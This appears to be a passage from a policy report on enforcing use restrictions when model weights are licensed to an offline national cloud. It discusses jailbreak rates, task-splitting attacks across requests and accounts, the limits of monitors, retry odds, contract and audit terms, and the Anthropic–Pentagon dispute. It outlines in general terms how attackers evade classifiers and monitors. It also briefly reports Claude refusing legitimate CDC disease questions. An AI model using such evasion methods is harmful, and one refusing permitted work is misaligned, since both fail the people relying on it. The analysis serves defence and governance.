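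Outside testers often report how long a successful attack takes. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that a team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed about 10 minutes to break one model and over seven hours to break another released six months later. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the increase at 40-fold for biological misuse. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and in February 2026 it announced an automated technique that generates them against the best-defended systems.

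The protection is also uneven. On one model, Davies' team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards against biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful requests, because companies had concentrated on a narrow set of dangers. Most clauses in an acceptable-use policy fall outside that set. Seven hours is an obstacle for one attacker, but a universal jailbreak can be shared with others. In the offline national cloud with quarterly updates, such a jailbreak could keep working for up to 100 days after the owner learned of it.

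### Estimating the misses at one site

Published figures come from other users, languages and attackers, so the owner should also measure recall at the national cloud. This is difficult because missed requests look like ordinary traffic. If the classifier misses 2 requests in 2 million, an expert who reads 10,000 random exchanges has about a 1% chance of seeing at least one of them.

The security agency could get a better measurement by planting requests, for example by sending 500 known prohibited ones through the normal route. The stack would discard any answers inside the TEE so that nobody receives them. If the classifier blocked 450, its recall on that set would be 90%, give or take about 3 percentage points. The agency would have to repeat the test for each category and each local language, since a good average can hide a bad result in one of them.

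The result also depends on which questions are asked. In Sharma and colleagues' bounty programme, only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, while more than 30 succeeded on the easiest. People who did not train the classifier should therefore write the planted requests and base them on what a real attacker would need. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of attack they thought to plant.

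### Harm that no single request reveals

A person can also divide a prohibited task into questions that are each permitted, then combine the answers. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested this by having one model divide the task and a stronger one answer the parts. The method gave a modest advantage on cybersecurity questions and a larger one on biology. A better classifier for single requests would not prevent this, because other people ask the same questions for good reasons.

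A monitor that reads the whole conversation has a better chance of catching a harmful task split across several requests. Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, including 582 in which a user split a harmful task into three to thirteen requests. They tested 17 monitor configurations, and their best approach, which judged the agent's actions instead of the words sent to it, scored 0.95 on split tasks. This score is the chance that the monitor rates a random harmful conversation as more suspicious than a random harmless one.

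The monitors did much worse when they had to raise the alarm at the right time. Pramod and colleagues gave credit only if the first warning came after the agent had committed to something harmful and before it had achieved the user's goal. By this standard, every monitor was poor at locating harm that had been split up. A warning after the last step can help an investigator, but by then the user already has the answer. The study also allowed monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, far more than the national cloud's customers would tolerate. A language model wrote the agents' replies and simulated their tools.

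Splitting a task across several accounts is even harder to detect. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what any monitor can do with requests alone. Three accounts that ask three innocent questions might belong to strangers, or to one person who combines the answers. If the requests, accounts and timing are identical in both cases, the monitor has to make the same decision, so it must either let the misuser finish or block the strangers.

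Sun and colleagues then tested ten policies on 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help. They allowed each policy to block at most 1% of the harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. On types of task the defences had not encountered before, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and all succeeded by the second.

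Their proof allows some defence if ordinary users return under recognisable identities, because a new account then stands out. That advantage disappears once attackers can retry and learn from each refusal. Sun and colleagues conclude that a service needs something beyond the requests themselves, such as reliable links between identities or a barrier to creating new ones. The national cloud's signed customer certificates could provide both if their issuer is careful.

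#### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose notable cases, so they are weak evidence of how common each kind of misuse is. But they show why the text of a request is sometimes not enough to identify misuse.

In one case, a buyer used Claude to obtain goods with military uses while hiding who would receive them. The requests involved price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, and Anthropic says they seemed "individually mundane". In another, an app company used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. The instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

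The dating apps sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or 169,000 a day. If a customer with that traffic joined the national cloud and each message took one request, prohibited requests would rise from 20 a day to about 169,000. A classifier that recognised only the original kind of prohibited use would still catch 18 a day, but its overall recall would drop from 90% to about 0.01%. So a licence that quotes a recall figure has to specify which prohibited uses the figure covers.

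Anthropic also found researchers using Claude to redesign toxins that could lead to either medicines or weapons. Its biology classifier let most of this work through by design, because it was meant to keep novices from making known weapons. A stricter threshold would block drug developers along with the toxin researchers. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in such technical work, and that only trusted users should have access to the most advanced biological abilities.

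Harm can also continue after a user's last request to the model. A consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance platform that covered about 25 million SIM cards for a state intelligence service. The finished platform ran on the customer's premises with a local model. Anthropic banned the consultant's account and stopped the development work, but the platform kept running.

### What monitoring an account adds

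An investigator who can see a whole account has much more evidence than a classifier does. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked part of a grant application for research on making a virus spread more easily. Staff investigated further because of the block and concerns about the named institution. They used account records to trace the request to a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models.

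OpenAI also combined several safeguards for Astra. It trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, added monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity, and planned to restrict the most advanced cyber abilities to selected testers at first.

Even a company that controls user accounts can't fully stop prohibited use by banning them. The operator of the virology platform returned within days of being banned. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed suspicious traffic with unrelated requests. Such networks also spread their traffic across Anthropic's own service and other companies' clouds, so no single company sees all of it.

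The model owner sees neither the national cloud's account records nor its prompts, so someone it has banned from its own service could reappear there under another name. Confidentiality also attracts some misusers. To hide its content, the virology platform used a service that retained no data. Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary for offering advanced biology safely. But Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does.

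A licensed stack could keep part of the benefit by adding a running risk score to each account's history inside the TEE and alerting the agency when the score is high. The owner could also send the stack descriptions of known misuse networks to compare with its traffic, and receive only the number of matches.

Because misuse is rare, most alerts would still be wrong, but their number would be more manageable. Suppose the site has 50,000 accounts, of which 10 are misusing the model. A monitor that catches 80% of them each week and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others would produce 258 alerts a week, of which 8, or about 3%, would be correct. The agency could realistically review 258 cases a week, but not 14,000 blocked requests. Reviewers would still have to open the sealed log or ask the customer to explain.

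### Does partial enforcement still help?

Despite these gaps, there is good evidence that imperfect safeguards can stop casual misusers and make the rest work harder. In another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher who wanted help with dangerous work on bird flu had to use the company's weakest models because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked the requests. Anthropic judged that the weakest models provided mostly clerical help. It also saw the Chinese AI company Zhipu give up on copying Fable 5's cyber abilities and turn to models with weaker safeguards.

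Even a successful jailbreak can make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two attacks that scatter and disguise a request. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. But because the loss depends on the attack, attackers can look for methods that reduce accuracy less.

Blocking also has a greater effect on long tasks. Sharma and colleagues give an illustrative model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If a process had ten steps and each needed a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes the steps are independent, which they would not be if the attacker had a universal jailbreak that worked on all of them.

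Retries weaken the argument too. If the national cloud's classifier has 90% recall and each reworded request has an independent 10% chance of getting through, an attacker has a 52% chance of succeeding within seven tries and a 90% chance within 22. Suppose 15 of the day's 20 prohibited requests come from people who give up after one block, and five from people who keep trying until they succeed. The classifier then prevents about 13 or 14 of the 20 rather than 18, and most of those who get through are the more determined users.

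Counting blocks makes the reply much stronger. An attacker who needed ten answers and succeeded once in ten tries would send about 100 requests and be blocked about 90 times. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an ordinary customer would have to send 90,000 requests to be blocked as often. The stack could therefore suspend accounts with an unusually high proportion of blocks long before most attackers finished. A simple limit of three blocks would not work, because a hospital that sends 5,000 requests a day would reach it on its first day.

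This works well against a customer who has one account and can't easily get another. But an operator that registered fake customers could spread the 90 blocks over 90 accounts.

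## Decide what to leave to contract and audit

An auditor could expose an operator's fake hospital customers by calling a few of them, but would first need the customer list and permission to call. Only a contract can give an outsider those rights. The model owner therefore has to decide which terms people will enforce, and negotiate the rights they need before delivering the weights.

### Software and contract compared

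| | Attested software | Contract and audit |
|---|---|---|
| What it can detect | Changed software, content the classifier recognises, exceeded quotas, expired licences | Fake customers, forbidden purposes, resold answers, careless staff, if somebody looks in the right place |
| Speed | Seconds for a request, minutes for a lapsed lease | Weeks for an audit, months or years for a lawsuit |
| Cost | High at the start, then little for each request | Low at the start, then staff and lawyers for each investigation |
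| Hold over a state | Good until the state breaks the hardware or takes over the key broker | Depends on whether the state obeys a court or arbitrator |
| After a breach | Can stop the service, but cannot recover copied weights | Can bring payment, correction or loss of the licence, but cannot recover copied weights either |

The software checks every request, while an auditor usually works from a sample. Suppose the national cloud has 400 customers and 8 of them are fake. An auditor who investigates 50 at random has a 66% chance of finding at least one fake, and one who investigates 150 has a 98% chance. At half a day per customer, the larger sample takes 75 working days instead of 25. The software can check a certificate with every request with almost no overhead, but it will accept all 8 fakes if someone has signed certificates for them.

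A state is harder to hold to a contract than a company. It may claim immunity in foreign courts or pass a law that overrides the agreement. The owner can ask the state to waive immunity and accept arbitration in a third country, but collecting any award may still depend on the state's cooperation.

The contract should also connect the two methods. If an audit finds fake customers, the owner should have the right to remove them from the signed list, so that the stack refuses any further requests from them. If the broker refuses a launch because the classifier is missing, the operator should have to explain who attempted the launch and why.

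### What the contract should contain

Existing terms cover some of this. Google's air-gapped terms require the customer to install releases, guard the machines and report breaches. Anthropic's usage policy applies to customers who buy through a reseller. The national cloud's contract would need more detail because the safeguards run on machines the model's developer doesn't own. The time periods below are examples.

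| Clause | What it could require |
|---|---|
| Audit rights | One planned and one unannounced audit a year, covering the customer list, the machines and the staff who run them |
| Notice of changes | 30 days' warning of a new company owner, subcontractor, building, processor model or network arrangement |
| Incident reporting | A first report within 24 hours if someone may have copied the weights or bypassed the classifier |
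| Flow-down of use terms | The same use restrictions in every customer's contract, and in the contracts of any reseller's customers |
| Suspension | The evidence needed to suspend a customer, who decides, and how the customer can appeal |
| Key withdrawal | A list of events that let the owner stop renewing leases, with a notice period for each |
| Dispute resolution | A named arbitrator, a decision within 30 days, and rules for running the service until then |

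If a government refuses to let a foreign company's staff into the building, the parties can appoint a local auditor with a security clearance, who tells the owner only whether the operator has met each term. The auditor, not the operator, should choose which machines and customers to examine.

To check terms about purpose, the auditor has to look beyond the national cloud's own records. If a police force says it uses the model to summarise court files, the auditor can ask to see some of the summaries and speak to the officers who requested them. This is slow and intrusive, but it could uncover a surveillance project whose individual prompts look harmless.

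Flow-down matters because the owner has a contract with the operator but usually none with the hospital. If the hospital resells the model's answers, the owner may have no right to sue the hospital. The operator should have to act against such a customer within a fixed time, and the owner should be able to suspend the customer if the operator doesn't. Each further reseller adds another contract and more delay, so the licence could limit resale to one layer.

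### A supplier that relied on its contract

A powerful customer can reject a use restriction, as the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) did in its dispute with Anthropic. The department had used special Claude Gov models since March 2025. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how little control Anthropic kept over those models.

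Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk but could not block anything. Anthropic could not see the scores or the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not access, change or shut down a model after delivery. It had trained the models to behave in certain ways, but its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare were purely contractual.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two bans. It argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that other suppliers would never hold "veto power" over the department.

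On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. He made it formal on 3 March, under two procurement laws.

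The department's written case came mainly from a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had led the negotiations. Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that its contract terms amounted to an "operational veto". Anthropic sued in two courts because each law had its own route for appeals.

### Two courts, two definitions of risk

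In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. The law at issue there covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin read it as a defence against hidden attacks, not against a supplier that openly insists on its terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon remained free to buy from someone else.

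Anthropic's lack of control over deployed models helped its case. The government had first warned of backdoors, but by the time of the ruling nobody disputed that Anthropic had no access to them once deployed. Independent testing helped too, since the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers evaluated each new version before using it. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

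A month later, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) quotes a wider definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had sometimes stopped government users from completing tasks. A disagreement about Claude's role in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed.

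The majority did not think Anthropic meant any harm, but it held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had argued that it had no kill switch. The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever.

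Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had deceptive and subversive acts in mind, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, makes a similar objection in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), arguing that the ruling undermines companies' freedom to set their own contract terms.

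The courts also disagreed about motive. The majority reasoned that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's public advocacy for years and acted only when contract talks failed (reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Lin gave more weight to what officials had said and done. On 4 March, for example, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

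Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, and neither is necessarily final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

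An attested stack would give its owner far more power over the model than Anthropic had. An owner that issues 30-minute leases cannot tell a judge that it has no way to shut the model down. On the majority's reading, the right to refuse a renewal might count as a risk that the owner will "deny" the product's function, even if the contract disclosed that right. The ruling applies only to US federal purchasing, but a ministry in another country could reach the same conclusion. The owner should therefore get the customer's written agreement to each control, including the off-switch, before delivering anything.

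### OpenAI's agreement with the same customer

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on 28 February, the day after Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the company's account and quotes parts of the contract.

| | Claude Gov before the dispute | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Where the models run | On the department's or its contractors' systems, through partner platforms | In the cloud only, and not on devices in the field |
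| Who controls the safeguards | Anthropic trains the model but cannot change it after delivery | OpenAI runs the safety software and updates the classifiers |
| Supplier's view of use | No access to prompts or risk scores | Security-cleared OpenAI staff "in the loop" |
| Permitted use | Broad government use, with two fixed bans | "All lawful purposes", with limits on surveillance, weapons and high-stakes decisions |
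| Remedy for a breach | Anthropic could stop supplying new models but could not shut down old ones | OpenAI could terminate the contract |

OpenAI says this arrangement lets it verify independently that the Pentagon respects its limits. It can check more than Anthropic could, but many of the limits concern purpose, which a classifier often cannot infer from a prompt. A clause added on 2 March bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and establishing intent would require an investigation. A leaked memo attributed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

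The wording on weapons might also permit more if policy changes, because it bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today. The published extract cites a dated version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but other passages refer simply to "applicable law". A clause that OpenAI has not published may tie those passages to today's law too. An owner that wants today's rules to keep applying should attach dated copies of them to the licence.

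According to OpenAI, the Pentagon accepted more technical control from OpenAI than it had ever faced from Anthropic. The most visible difference was that OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". A government may therefore reject a supplier because it disagrees with the supplier's usage rules, even if it accepts much stronger safeguards from another supplier whose rules it agrees with.

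OpenAI's model also depends on the cloud connection and on OpenAI staff nearby. An offline national cloud would have neither, so its owner would have to replace them with the measured classifier, the security agency and an auditor.

### How customers obtain exceptions

In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Questions about dangerous diseases are normal work for that agency, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to adjust the service. The national cloud will have similar customers, so its contract needs a procedure for exceptions.

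The parties should settle exceptions before anyone needs them, because a commander or a surgeon cannot wait for a foreign company to answer the phone. In the Pentagon dispute, Michael said Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time for permission to cross one of its two red lines. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies, but whatever Anthropic meant, the procedure Michael described would not work well.

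In 2025, Microsoft let some customers of its Azure OpenAI service apply for looser content filters and, separately, for an exemption from abuse monitoring. Separate applications make sense because a customer with neither filters nor monitoring could misuse the model without leaving a trace. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing dangerous capabilities, allowed reduced safeguards for trusted users if other controls gave equivalent assurance. It also required Anthropic to document how a model covered by its stricter safeguards would meet the standard in a partner's environment, even if the partner's safeguards differed.

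In the national cloud, a virus laboratory could apply like this:

1. The laboratory names the project, the staff involved and the category of question that the classifier keeps blocking.
2. The security agency checks that the laboratory and the project exist, and an expert approved by both sides reviews the need.
3. The owner signs a settings file that raises the threshold for that category only. The file names the laboratory's certificate and expires after 90 days.
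4. The stack applies the looser setting only to requests that carry the certificate, and keeps sealed logs of them for the auditor.

The operator cannot grant exceptions under this procedure, since it might give one to any customer that paid enough. The owner may want to rule out some exceptions altogether, as Anthropic does for ransomware in its programme for security testers.

### Remote withdrawal as a remedy and a threat

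The owner's fastest remedy is to refuse to renew a lease, which needs no court. An owner that first had to prove misuse in court might win long after the harm was done. Anthropic filed its appeals case on 9 March 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and was still waiting for a decision on rehearing 256 days later. The national cloud would answer 512 million requests in that time.

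The operator has reason to fear the same power. A foreign company could interrupt service to hospitals and ministries over a disputed invoice, and its government could order it to do so for political reasons. US export controls had already led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone. The Pentagon worried about losing access even though its supplier was American.

The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude, even though it called the model a significant security risk. This suggests that replacing a model can take a customer that much time. A national health service with fewer engineers would probably need at least as long.

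Several compromises could make withdrawal less abrupt.

| Compromise | How it could work in the national cloud | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | 180 days for a disagreement about money or policy | Misuse can continue during the notice period |
| Reduced service | 5 of the 20 copies keep serving hospitals, with about 500,000 requests a day | Other agencies could use hospital accounts |
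| Escrow | A third party may renew leases if the owner goes bankrupt | The third party becomes a target for thieves and governments |
| Shared control | Any two of the owner, the agency and a neutral arbitrator can renew leases | The arbitrator decides every serious dispute |

If the owner of the weights fails, a third party should have only the authority to renew leases for stacks that the owner has already approved. The classifier would then stay in place, though it would grow out of date unless someone could also sign updates. Ordinary software escrow, in which a third party holds the source code and hands it to the customer if the supplier fails, would be a mistake here because the customer would get readable weights.

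Shared control is the fairest way to handle most disputes. The owner would need the arbitrator's agreement to shut down the service over an invoice, as would the agency to keep a seriously abusive service running. But at an offline site, the broker's hardware sits in the agency's building, so the arrangement depends on the agency being unable to break into it.

The notice period should depend on what the owner is trying to stop. If one customer misuses the model, only that customer should be suspended, not service to the whole country. If a flaw could expose the weights, the owner should be able to stop every affected copy at once without anyone else's agreement. The arbitrator should then review the decision within a few days, and service should resume if the arbitrator disagrees with it. If the owner of an extremely dangerous model finds even that arrangement unacceptable, it should not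 license the weights to this operator.

### What EU and export rules require

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable models. Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories with the most capable models commit to reducing serious risks and protecting the weights. The code lists filtering of inputs and outputs as an example of a safeguard, but it does not require owners to put a classifier in every licensed deployment or to release keys only to a stack that contains one.

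The code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents affect a licence more directly. A signatory should send a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of the weights, and ten days for a death. An owner cannot meet these deadlines if the operator takes a month to report an incident to it, so the 24-hour clause is worth insisting on. The Act does not apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, so the contract may be the only source of such duties in those deployments.

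Export rules mainly determine who may receive a model, not which filter must come with it. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. In May, it announced that it would withdraw the rule before companies had to comply. Other US controls can still apply because of the recipient or the intended use, such as supporting weapons of mass destruction. The government can also restrict a single model, as it did with Fable 5.

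The national cloud's owner therefore needs legal advice before it ships the weights and again before each major update. The contract should say what happens if a new rule forbids renewals, because an agreed notice period cannot override the law.

### Assigning each term

For the national cloud, the division could look like this. "Both" means the software enforces part of the term and people have to check the rest.

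| Kind of term | Enforced by | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved classifier and settings | Technology | Withholds the key from any other stack | Examine each build before approving it |
| Request limits and expiry dates | Technology | Counts requests and stops at the limit | Agree the limits and protect the counter |
| Prohibited content | Both | Blocks what the classifier recognises | Test for misses and hear appeals |
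| Approved customers and countries | Both | Checks signed certificates | Confirm that customers are real and eligible |
| Exceptions for trusted users | Both | Applies a looser setting to one certificate | Review the need and renew or end the exception |
| Classifier updates | Both | Rejects versions below the minimum | Inspect updates and settle disputes |
| Forbidden purposes, such as mass surveillance | Contract | At best, flags suspicious patterns | Audit projects and investigate complaints |
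| Resale of answers, or training a rival model on them | Contract | At best, limits volume | Investigate and sue |
| Human review of important decisions | Both | Withholds an answer until a reviewer signs | Check that reviewers read what they sign |
| Physical security | Contract | Accepts only registered machines | Inspect the building, the machines and repairs |
| Incident reports and notice of changes | Contract | Can send automatic alerts | Report promptly and penalise delays |
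| Suspension and key withdrawal | Both | Ends access when a lease or certificate lapses | Decide whether withdrawal is justified |
| Deletion when the licence ends | Both | Erases the key and decrypted weights | Confirm that staff have deleted stored copies |
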